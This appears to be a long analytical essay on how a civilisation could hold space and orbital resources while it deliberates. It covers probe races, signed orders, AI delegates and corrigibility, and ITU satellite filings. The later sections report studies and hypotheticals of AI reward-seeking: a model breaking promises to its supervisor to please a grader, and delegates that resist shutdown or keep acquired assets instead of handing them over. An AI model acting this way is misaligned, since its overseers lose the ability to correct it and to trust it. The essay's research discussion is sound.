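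These figures are guesses, but they leave a lot of room for error. A billionth of ten exabytes is ten gigabytes, enough for an instruction thousands of books long. An antenna takes more resources than a line of code, but the probe can build it after launching the next wave, when a delay no longer loses territory. The design does very well on the first of the three conditions, using few resources.

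### Whether competition burns everything

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a race to settle stars in which patient settlers never get the chance to wait. The economist Robin Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that each colony acts for itself, that an empty star belongs to whoever lands first, and that the race runs long enough for small differences in speed to decide who leads.

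In his model, a colony gathers resources *R* and then launches seeds that cost *C* each. If it must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the flight, its expected number of daughter colonies is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Suppose one seed in a hundred survives. A colony that waits until it can make 1,000 seeds will have ten daughters. One that leaves sooner, with 100 seeds, will have only one daughter, but its line will survive and reach the next empty stars first. Hanson shows that the settlers at the front therefore travel at the highest average speed at which they can still replace themselves, so *G* falls to exactly 1. Each colony puts all its growth into seeds, and all but one of the seeds die.

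Settlers who fall behind keep the same preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If he is right, nobody at the frontier would be waiting for orders, because anyone willing to wait would already have fallen behind.

Shulman's main reply is that the reachable universe is too small for this kind of selection to have much effect. The accelerating expansion of space puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, and over that distance a speed disadvantage of a trillionth matters less than chance differences in the spacing of stars. If there were no limit, the same disadvantage would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts could surround them.

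He also doubts that the probes' values would drift. Living things mutate because they copy their genes imperfectly, but a computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct the odd one out. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between checks, the chance that two out of three copies go wrong at the same place is about three in a billion billion. In an April 1998 message about his paper, however, Hanson wrote that it was not clear how much such machines would mutate.

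Finally, Shulman argues that taking a solar system apart for a tiny gain in speed makes sense only while there is empty territory ahead. The Eudaimonians would do some of this at first, because it would eventually get them more stars. They would stop well before the universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they reached.

Hanson largely agreed in a comment under Shulman's post. He wrote that someone who controlled a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the resources left unburned, provided they first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used each star only once it was too far behind the front to matter. He added that this takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is true if the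 programming works as intended, but someone must still want to program the probe to be patient, and must do so before launch.

Two later papers support Shulman. Hanson's model needs many short hops, with a new chance for selection at each one, but *Eternity in six hours* needs only two or three. Sandberg adds that dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Once settlers have gathered enough energy to reach that speed, more fuel gains them little, so most of the resources they pass should survive. He makes an exception for rivals who have both reached the limit, since each might then launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning.

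Sandberg's calculations also show why a racing probe would find it hard to leave the nearest systems alone. People might care about these systems most, but they are also the most useful as fuel. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, and they arrive after 240 years. Its poorer rival can manage only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives first, after 214 years.

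Within the solar system, Arden can't rely on having few generations. Machines that double every month go through 120 generations in ten years, so Arden has to rely on error correction and the original program. In Hanson's *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If Arden and Boral can agree on a speed limit or a border before they launch, neither has to burn anything to keep up.

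### Holding while the stars burn

After a probe lands and sends copies of itself onward, it has to hold what it has claimed. Meanwhile, the stars keep shining, and the light that escapes into space is lost.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, studied civilisations that settle a large region and then deliberately stay almost inactive for a very long time. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. They calculate that an average star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. If machines can eventually convert mass to energy directly, for example with black holes, the energy lost as starlight is negligible. If they can't, starlight is a much larger share of the usable energy. Even then, a short wait loses very little, because stars like the Sun burn for so long.

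A probe that expects a longer wait could save a star's energy for later, either by capturing its light and storing the energy or by removing gas so that the star burns more slowly. Both require industry on the scale of a swarm, and building a swarm uses up a planet. If Arden's citizens then decide to leave most of space as it is, their order will reach systems that the probes have already rebuilt. But if a probe is ordered to touch nothing, the star burns fuel that the citizens would have needed had they decided otherwise. Whoever programs the probe has to choose between these losses before anyone knows which matters more.

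A bigger choice is whether to bring distant matter home. Because space is expanding, clusters of galaxies will lose contact with one another in about 100 billion years. A civilisation that cares about staying connected would want to move the matter before then. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that this could give it about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, but that only 7.7% of the reachable matter would be left after powering the journey. A civilisation that wants happy lives and doesn't mind where they are would leave the matter in place and keep far more of it. The probes can wait a long time for a decision, but the longer they wait, the less they can bring back.

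Sandberg and colleagues thought that waiting might even increase the amount of computing possible with a given supply of energy. Under a law of physics called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The background temperature of space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so the same energy could support roughly 10³⁰ times as much computing. They suggest that quantum effects might make it sensible to start sooner, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature would have fallen by a factor of about 300 million.

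Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in this argument. Instead of releasing its waste heat into the sky, a computer can pass the disorder to any nearby system that isn't yet fully mixed, such as a hot body beside a cold one. One unit of order then erases one bit of error whatever the temperature of space, so a civilisation can compute today without giving anything up. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the order in it. Sandberg had confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly.

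The reply by Bennett and colleagues removes the advantage of waiting, but a civilisation still loses little by waiting. The reply also adds to the pressure to move first, because they conclude that the cooling of space is an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is already lifeless and evenly mixed. A civilisation could use that matter to enclose part of the background radiation and exploit the difference in temperature later.

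Both papers also measure a resource mainly by the computing or physical work it can do. Sandberg and colleagues say that nearly all goals benefit from more information processing, and that their case fails if value can come from energy without computation. A holding rule based on their figures would protect fuel and mass, but not a landscape or a planet where life might start.

Holding resources also requires guards. Sandberg and colleagues would leave machines behind to stop invaders, young civilisations and impatient members of the home civilisation from using anything early. They cite a result that a system has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backup copies at a slowly falling rate. Shulman admitted that the need for defence could spoil plans that run for trillions of years, and said that the holder could then at least use the resources quickly. Sandberg's 2018 paper suggests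 a harsher deterrent. A settler who can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy a system rather than surrender it, so that an invader would gain nothing, though carrying out the threat would also end any later choice about how to use that system.

### Whose orders count

A probe 1,000 light years from home has to wait at least 2,000 years for an answer to any question it sends back. Sandberg and colleagues put the one-way delay across a large supercluster at 326 million years. The probe's AI therefore has to judge any message by rules it already has.

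Arden could sign its orders. It would keep a secret number at home and give every probe a matching public number, which the probe could use to check that the sender knew the secret. The probe couldn't tell who the sender was or how they learned the secret. Over 25,000 years, someone might steal the secret, lose it or find a way to forge signatures. Replacing it is risky, because a thief could use the stolen secret to sign a replacement and lock Arden out. Arden could divide the power to give orders among seven institutions and require five signatures. That protects against one thief, but only while at least five of the institutions still exist and deserve the power.

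Suppose that officers seize Arden's transmitter in year 8 and order every probe to build weapons, and that the restored government cancels the order in year 12. A probe 1,000 light years away receives the two messages in years 1,008 and 1,012. The gap is four years at any distance, so a rule to wait 50 years before acting would keep every probe from building the weapons. The rule fails if the officers stay in power for 60 years, because the cancellation arrives after the wait has ended. It also fails if they are never overthrown, because the probes receive a properly signed order and no cancellation.

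MacAskill describes a way to rely less on whoever controls the transmitter. A government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload an original copy to check that its successors still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US constitution means. A probe could carry such an AI and refuse any order that violated its charter. This would block many bad orders, but it would also block a good one if Arden's citizens, after long reflection, rejected something in the charter.

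Arden might also want to cancel the mission. A coasting probe has fuel to stop but not to return, so in practice a recall is a radio message telling it to shut down, which works only if the probe obeys. Arden could use force only against a probe slow enough to overtake. A pursuer at 99% of light speed could leave 239 years after a probe travelling at 80% and still beat it to a star 1,000 light years away. If the first probe also flies at 99%, and dust keeps anything from going much faster, only light can catch it. In a March 1998 exchange about his model, Hanson wrote that the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead of the frontier grows roughly exponentially with their lead.

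Slower probes are easier to correct and give people more time to think, but they reach fewer galaxies. At 50% of light speed, Arden could reach 116 million galaxies instead of the 4.1 billion that faster probes could reach. If it worries about Boral, it will choose the faster ones. Once the probes have arrived, a shutdown order can stop the machines but can't restore a planet they have already dismantled.

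### Rules to write before launch

Sandberg concludes that settlers lose the ability to enforce agreements over great distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people might want to work out some things that should hold for all their descendants before they spread too far to coordinate. Even a probe built only to wait needs several such rules.

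| Situation | One possible rule, and what it favours | Another, and what it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No orders yet | Build only an antenna and a guard: favours leaving places as they are | Build a full swarm: favours uses that need energy and industry |
| The probe finds life | Leave the system alone: gives life priority over the claim | Hold the system and ask home: lets building start before the answer comes |
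| Another settler arrives | Share: favours peace and whoever turns up | Destroy the system rather than lose it: puts ownership above any use |
| Two signed orders conflict | Obey the later one: favours whoever holds power at home last | Do nothing until they agree: gives each side a veto |
| Orders never come | Wait forever: amounts to choosing an empty universe | Create people to decide: assumes that creating them is good |

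The last row is the hardest because the probe can't tell why home is silent. Home may still be thinking, its people may be dead, or someone may be jamming the signal. A time limit would cut off a reflection that merely ran long, but without one, a disaster on Earth would leave billions of galaxies under guard with nobody left to use them. As a compromise, the probe's AI could continue the reflection itself from a record of the debate so far. Arden would then have to decide before launch which AI it trusts to finish its thinking, a choice Torges said no amount of delegation could avoid.

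Sandberg and colleagues suggest hedging. If a civilisation can't renegotiate its plan after launch, it can at least leave room in the plan for more than one theory of value. Arden might reserve some galaxies for each of the views its citizens now take seriously. The shares would reflect today's opinions, but no single view would get everything by default.

The rule about other people's launches gives the probes the most power. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a dominant group might fill the universe with "police probes" without wanting to use any of it, just to stop dissidents from escaping or rivals from getting there first. These probes could remain almost invisible, and a single decision-maker could write their programming, which could then be unchangeable. Arden's waiting probes would need much the same equipment and orders to keep everyone else out, so Boral's citizens, who would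 have no key and no vote, would find it hard to tell the two fleets apart.

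## AI that acquires resources while people deliberate

Factories, patents, launch sites and alliances need more attention than a probe on an empty asteroid, which can follow simple rules for years. To keep its share of them through ten years of thought, Arden needs someone to trade, invest, negotiate and guard against attack every day, while Boral's AI systems do the same for Boral. Arden's citizens could do this work only by giving up much of the time they had set aside for thinking, so in a delegated claim they leave it to AI.

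### Matching a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) asks whether such delegates could keep up. Christiano imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals people don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could expect to decide how 99% of the universe is used only if they can gain influence as effectively as the AI can. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can use once they know what they want.

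Christiano thinks an AI working for people could easily copy most of the ways an unaligned AI might gather resources. If an unaligned AI could make a billion dollars from some trade, for example, the AI working for people could make the same trade and put the money in their account. He gives two exceptions. The first is a group that prefers to work with people who share its values. This helps more when those values are common, so a minority can't copy this strategy from a majority, though a majority can copy it from a minority. The second is a parliament with obscure rules, which might allow manoeuvres that help only one set of values. Everyone else would then need to be able to set up a different parliament.

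Christiano acknowledged that he had no clean argument for the assumption. In the comments under his post, Wei Dai, a persistent critic of his proposals, suggested treating the assumption as a goal that people would work to make true. It would be a good goal only if it were feasible and if flexible influence got people most of what they really want.

### The games behind the name

The name comes from a proof about board games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't work for chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage. It also doesn't show what a good strategy would be.

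Arden, by contrast, acts at the same time as Boral, starts from different territory, and wants a share of the resources rather than a win. Christiano therefore relied on another result, from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a prize of fixed size. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can expect at least that fraction of the prize if it knows how the other players choose their actions.

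Suppose outsiders make up 1% of the players, so that *k* is 100. The coalition splits into 99 teams, each as large as the group of outsiders, and each team independently chooses its actions the way the outsiders do. Nothing now distinguishes the 100 groups, so each expects 1% of the prize, and the coalition expects 99%.

A majority smaller than two thirds, such as 60% of the players, is guaranteed only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better bound is possible, as a small game shows. Five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. If two allies always pick different colours, one of them is always in the smaller group. The other three do best by putting one of their own in that group too, which gets them half the prize between them. Taylor also showed that in some games any majority can take nearly everything,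 so a coalition with less than half the players has no useful guarantee.

The theorem therefore gives little assurance to two powers of roughly equal size. Arden can count on half if it has 51% of the resources, but on nothing if it has 49%.

Taylor also noted that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. Boral might plan to mine the asteroids nearest its bases, but that plan is no use to Arden, whose bases are elsewhere. Arden would have to copy the method by which Boral turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how to do that. Christiano answered, in a reply to Dai, that an aligned AI wouldn't need to watch its rival, because it would have an equally good procedure for finding plans of its own. The assumption then depends on whether AI that works for people can be as capable as AI that doesn't.

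### Separating the thinking from the contest

In 2021 Christiano proposed using such delegates to protect deliberation, by which he meant thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking to other people and settling disagreements. He feared that competition would push deliberation off course as AI made competition faster and more complicated. Competition includes making money, building infrastructure, campaigning for office and fighting wars. It rewards people for becoming the kind of person who can win, adopting whatever ideas spread best, and handing decisions to whichever AI is available first.

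Arden and Boral could pause the competition while they think, but they would have to stop both the fighting and any economic growth that might give one side an advantage later. They could also compete first and think afterwards, as people sometimes do now. But after decades of a war economy, Arden's citizens would be different people, and the winners' values would partly be the ones that had helped them win.

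Christiano's alternative was to "decouple" the two activities. Arden and Boral would each use AI systems to earn money, fight if necessary and keep their people safe. The citizens' own efforts would eventually be too small to affect the contest, so they could ignore it and think. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI how to use the influence it had accumulated. If the AI systems shielded them well enough, their conclusions would hardly depend on how the contest had gone.

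Misaligned AI would have the opposite effect. The best way to compete would be to empower systems whose goal is to compete, and those systems would eventually compete with their owners too. People's long-term goals would then depend on which goals are easiest to give a capable AI.

For this to work, the delegates need discretion to act while the citizens aren't watching. The probe designs limited this problem by giving the probes few decisions to make. A delegate running Arden's industry and defences would make thousands of decisions a day, and some would affect which options the citizens still had when they finished deliberating.

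### An AI that obeys and an AI that wins

Dai's main objection was that a delegate can't be both obedient and competitive. Arden would want its AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Dai understood this to mean an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences. But people are poor long-term planners, and an AI that defers to their mistakes will do worse than one that works out their real goals and pursues them as effectively as it can. Unaligned rivals could also exploit those mistakes. Some winning strategies may be too subtle for the user to understand, and an AI that adopts only plans its user understands would miss them.

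Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to starting a car company because car companies are profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Dai thought Christiano seemed to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that AI built around such narrow wishes was only a step in training more capable systems, not what people would deploy. He said the preferences that mattered were those the user would have on reflection, about near-term matters such as staying informed, staying in control and gaining resources.

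Dai then asked what would happen if a user pressed the off switch while the AI believed that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people's considered preferences might favour an AI that wasn't corrigible. He suggested people might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard against error.

Arden has a particular reason to enforce it. Its citizens appointed the delegate because they hadn't finished reflecting, so an AI that acts on their considered preferences has to predict the result of the reflection it is supposed to wait for. If it predicts wrongly, it may resist people who have good reason to stop it. An AI that always obeys an order to stop or to hand over its assets would sometimes fall behind Boral because its owners made a mistake, but Arden has to accept such losses to keep the choice with its citizens. Christiano himself thought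 it much worse for an AI to estimate the user's values and optimise for them than to get into a good position and ask the user later.

Dai also worried about the kind of resources a delegate would collect. A rival might get resources useful to itself by using up things that people would later find they valued. If Arden's AI did the same, it might destroy what Arden wanted before Arden found out what that was. Dai dropped this objection because Christiano intended the arrangement to be temporary, lasting perhaps 1,000 years and ending before anyone used most of the universe's resources. That answer works for distant galaxies, but machines that double every month could consume everything near Earth within a few years, including the Moon and Mercury, and Arden's citizens may care most about these nearby places.

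### Advantages a delegate can't copy

Christiano's post listed eleven ways the assumption might fail, and Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups in the same comment thread. One group covers goals that make influence easier to gain. It's easier to build an AI or run an institution to pursue a goal if someone can check the results. Simple goals are also easier for many people to coordinate around.

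Boral can score its AI on tonnes of metal mined. Arden wants its AI to gain whatever will be most useful to citizens who haven't decided how to use it, and nobody will be able to score that for ten years. Arden could instead score its AI on money or territory, which are easy to count, but neither would show whether the holdings leave every later use open. An AI judged by territory would have no reason to leave a valley undeveloped if developing it helped to secure the next one.

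Even a small delay matters when growth compounds. Suppose Boral's machines double every month and Arden's take 1% longer to double because they pause for checks. After 50 months, Boral has about 40% more machines than Arden. If the checks make each doubling take 10% longer, Boral has about 23 times as many. Shulman's estimate that a deferred instruction would slow a probe by a trillionth of its speed depended on the instruction being a fixed piece of data. A delegate that keeps consulting people would lose time at every doubling.

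Finnveden's second group covers contests in which the size of the prize can change, whereas Taylor's theorem requires it to be fixed. A power can threaten to destroy resources to get a larger share, and some powers may simply want others to have less. Small groups can also leave it to larger ones to provide shared benefits such as a lower risk of extinction.

A threat may work for Boral and fail for Arden even if the two are equally strong. Suppose each values its own use of space at 100. Arden thinks Boral's use would be worth 40, while Boral thinks Arden's would be worth nothing. A war would have a 50% chance of destroying everything, and each side would have a 25% chance of winning. If Boral demands that Arden give way, Arden does, because fighting is worth 25 + 10 = 35 to Arden and giving way is worth 40. If Arden makes the same demand, Boral fights, because fighting is worth 25 to Boral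 and giving way is worth 0.

People who are still reflecting may be especially vulnerable to this. If they aren't sure their own values are right, they have reason to see some good in a rival's plans, and a rival without such doubts can exploit that. Arden could order its delegate never to yield to threats, but it would be accepting some risk of a war that left nothing to decide about.

The last of Finnveden's groups comes from things people want besides influence. They want to stay alive, keep in touch with the world and remain sane, so part of Arden's wealth has to go towards protecting them, while an AI with no people to protect can spend everything on growth. In the comments, Christiano added that some owners might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, in which case they would lose their claim without any rival taking it.

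### Persuasion

Decoupling is hardest when people talk to each other. Arden's citizens need to talk to Boral's, because they may learn from Boral's experience and will eventually have to settle their disagreements with Boral's citizens. But Boral can use the same conversations to mislead them or play on their fears. If it convinces enough of Arden's citizens that they have always wanted what Boral wants, Arden's AI can defend every asteroid for ten years and then hand them all to Boral on its own citizens' instructions.

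The danger of manipulation also creates a new race, because each side has a reason to become smarter faster, both to influence the other and to resist being influenced. This race may push people to rely on AI advisers they don't yet trust, which decoupling was meant to prevent.

Christiano considered letting the two groups deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. But when they met again, each would have to wonder whether the other had become hostile. They might share detailed records of what they had done to show that they were still negotiating in good faith. They could also agree on rules against manipulation before either became much better at it. He didn't expect any of this to separate deliberation from competition completely, and wrote that he wished he had a better story.

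Arden might ask its AI to screen messages from abroad, blocking lies while letting honest arguments through. But many attempts to persuade are neither clearly honest nor clearly manipulative, so the AI would have to decide which arguments Arden's citizens heard. A cautious filter would favour the opinions they already held, while a permissive one would favour whoever was best at persuasion. Even an AI that acquired resources without bias could therefore influence the decision about their use by controlling what people learned.

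### What competition corrects

Christiano also saw a drawback if delegation works. An arrangement that protects people from competition also lets them keep their influence despite some kinds of foolishness. He imagined one person who never bothers to think about what her resources are for, a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to absurd conclusions, and someone so careless that he eventually builds a misaligned AI or drives himself insane. Today all of them would gradually lose influence to more capable people. With good delegates, each would keep a full share and might spend it on something nobody really likes.

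He still favoured decoupling, though he called his views unsettled. He thought careful deliberators could impose some of the discipline on themselves by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorsed those choices. Societies could also keep some safe forms of competition. For example, states might compete to be good places to live, which would be much better than competing at war.

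Competition exposes mistakes about facts much better than mistakes about values. A community that misunderstands disease or engineering will usually do worse than its neighbours. But a society can grow rich on slavery or factory farming, and one that gives up something profitable for good moral reasons may fall behind as a result. Arden could therefore test its factual beliefs with experiments and forecasts while shielding its moral debate from competition, though it would still have no outside check if that debate went wrong.

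### Whether training to acquire makes an agent want to keep

This assumes that the delegate will hand over what it has gathered. Arden wants an agent that is very good at acquiring resources but doesn't care how people finally use them. An engineer could write down such a goal, but today's AI systems get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which they try many responses and the rewarded ones become more likely. They may learn something other than what the designer meant to reward.

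An AI's reward can give it a reason to keep the resources it acquires. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Suppose Arden gives its AI 100 points when citizens put an asteroid to the use they have chosen. To encourage the AI along the way, Arden also gives it 2 points for every year it holds the asteroid, until the handover. An AI that plans more than 50 years ahead and doesn't discount later points will earn more by never handing the asteroid over. Arden could remove the yearly points, but the AI might then go for decades without any feedback on whether it was doing well.

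A habit can also spread when nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for this that is already familiar from evolutionary biology. For a trait visible in a model's output, the change in its average level during a training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which training changes the probability of that response. The covariance is positive if training tends to favour responses that show the trait. Suppose half of an AI's plans include a way to stop other people from taking back an asset. If a training step makes those plans 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and the share of such plans rises from 50% to 55%. This could happen even if the reward were for profit alone, because plans that protect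 assets from everyone, including their owners, also happened to earn more.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model from the Qwen family. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint about the answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely matched how this habit grew.

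The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on something that goes along with success, even if it isn't part of the reward. It used a very small model and simple sums, so it can't show how strongly a capable agent would come to protect its holdings. In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that traits linked to lower reward declined, which suggests a remedy. Arden could include many exercises in which the agent earns more by giving up an asset on request. The exercises would need to cover money, territory and military power, in case the agent learned to give up only one of them.

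A harder problem is that an agent may give up assets only because it expects a reward for doing so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this motive in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

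| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version adapted its behavior much more to what it believed the grader preferred, and sometimes did so even when it acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with its developers' wishes. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

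An agent like the late version might look after Arden's property perfectly while it expected someone to score its conduct, but it might behave differently once it controlled the scoring or believed nobody would ever score it again. A final handover gives it good reason to believe it won't be scored again. The experiments didn't test this. The tasks were short, the agents held no valuable property, and the method can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to gain power later.

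The effect also doesn't appear in every model. A student on an AI safety course (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. That is encouraging for Olmo, but we don't know which difference between the models or their training was responsible.

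Variety in training may be part of the answer. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which an AI can either learn a separate habit for each kind of task or reason about what will earn reward. Over 1,000 rounds of training, reasoning about reward can be practised in every round, while each habit gets 100 rounds if there are ten kinds of task and only one if there are 1,000. In this model, enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

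Arden would need to train its delegate on varied tasks, because the delegate has to run mines, negotiate treaties and defend spacecraft. Keeping control of resources is also useful in nearly all of those tasks, so the same pressure might favour an agent that values control for its own sake. This is an extrapolation, since the framework is about how traits spread and doesn't establish that this one will. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training well, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It notes that some training techniques can help well-intentioned motives fit almost as well.

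Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic situations improved models' behaviour on a range of other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, using 100 training steps. The model improved in subject areas outside its training and resisted prompts that urged it to take on a harmful persona. Results were much weaker on the other models tested. Samyani and Jozdien attributed this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

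This is the most hopeful result for Arden, because corrigibility is the trait its delegate most needs. But accepting correction in a conversation is much less demanding than giving up half the solar system after ten years of acquiring it. Arden could start with smaller transfers, ordering the delegate to give up factories, then fleets, then asteroids. If the delegate obeyed all of 1,000 such orders, Arden could be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than three in a thousand. That figure would apply only to orders like the ones Arden had tested. The delegate would know during every test that Arden could punish a refusal, but by the final handover it might be too strong for Arden to punish.

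## Legal rights held without use: orbits, the Moon, the seabed and Antarctica

If other states recognised Arden's right to an asteroid, Arden could hold it untouched, without probes or a delegate. A legal claim uses almost no material, a later agreement can undo it, and it creates no workforce with an interest in one particular use. But it lasts only as long as others respect an unused right. States have tried such rights for decades in orbit, on the ocean floor and in Antarctica, under very different rules.

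### Places in orbit

Two satellite systems that use the same radio frequencies over the same part of the Earth can interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the register that helps determine which system must give way. The ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems* outlines the procedure. A government publishes its plan, works with other governments to resolve possible interference, and notifies the ITU of the frequencies, which the ITU then records. Systems with later filings generally have to work around those with earlier ones. The right covers frequencies rather than the orbit itself, but a satellite is of little use if it can't transmit.

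Filing is cheap compared with building a satellite, so governments have filed for satellites that nobody was ready to build. According to Dunstan's *When the Assembly Line Breaks Down* (2026), these "paper satellites" first drew attention as a problem in 1990. Tonga's government applied for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on the equator. It had no realistic plan to launch anything, but it received six positions and later rented some to foreign operators.

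A company can also file in good faith and then fail to build its system. Teledesic, an American company, planned 840 satellites in the 1990s, cut the number to 288, and gave back its licence in 2003 after launching a single test satellite.

For a long time, one working satellite within seven years was enough to secure the rights to a whole constellation. In 2019, after years of filings for hundreds or thousands of satellites at a time, an ITU conference added deadlines in certain frequency bands. A holder still has seven years to launch its first satellite, but it then needs a tenth of the constellation in orbit after nine years, half after 12 and all of it after 14. If it falls short at nine years, it keeps the right to ten times the number it has in orbit. At 12 years it keeps the right to twice that number, and at 14 only to the satellites already in orbit. A filing for 5,000 satellites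 with 40 in orbit after nine years would therefore shrink to 400.

In April 2025, an ITU list showed four large constellations that had passed the 10% deadline, each with almost exactly the required number of satellites.

| Filing | Government that filed | Satellites planned | One tenth of the plan | Satellites listed as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM-1 | Norway | 4,408 | 441 | 442 |
| L5 | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 269 | 279 |
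| STEAM-2 | Norway | 1,312 | 131 | 133 |
| MCSAT LEO | France | 774 | 77 | 77 |

The list may record what operators had in orbit at the deadline, and some have probably launched many more satellites since. Other holders had barely started. The list shows one satellite each for a French filing that covered 5,538 and two American filings that covered 1,584 each. These holders hadn't broken any rule, because their 10% deadlines hadn't arrived.

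Under this timetable, Arden could hold 5,000 places for almost nine years with one satellite, but it would then need 500 satellites in orbit a year before its period of reflection ended. To build them in time, it would have to decide several years earlier what kind of satellite it wanted.

The deadlines haven't discouraged large filings. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025. Two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues from the scale alone that the filing is not a near-term deployment plan. If the ITU's deadlines apply to both constellations, China needs one satellite in each by the end of 2032 and about 9,700 in each by the end of 2034.

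A company also needs a national licence. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues it, and the FCC's older rules were stricter than the ITU's. Operators had to launch half their satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and post a bond that rose from $1 million to $5 million, because the FCC wanted to stop companies from hoarding frequencies. SpaceX asked for an exemption from the deadlines and the bond when it applied to launch up to a million orbital data centres.

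The FCC often waived or extended its deadlines. Dunstan cites Amazon's count of 21 waivers or extensions since 1997, mostly for single satellites. Amazon then asked for the largest one yet, because it expected to have only about 700 of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by July 2026, when it needed 1,616. Dunstan compares the FCC to a gym that sells memberships on the assumption that most members will never come. Rival operators, however, have to plan around every licensed satellite, so an unused right burdens them even when its holder spends almost nothing to keep it.

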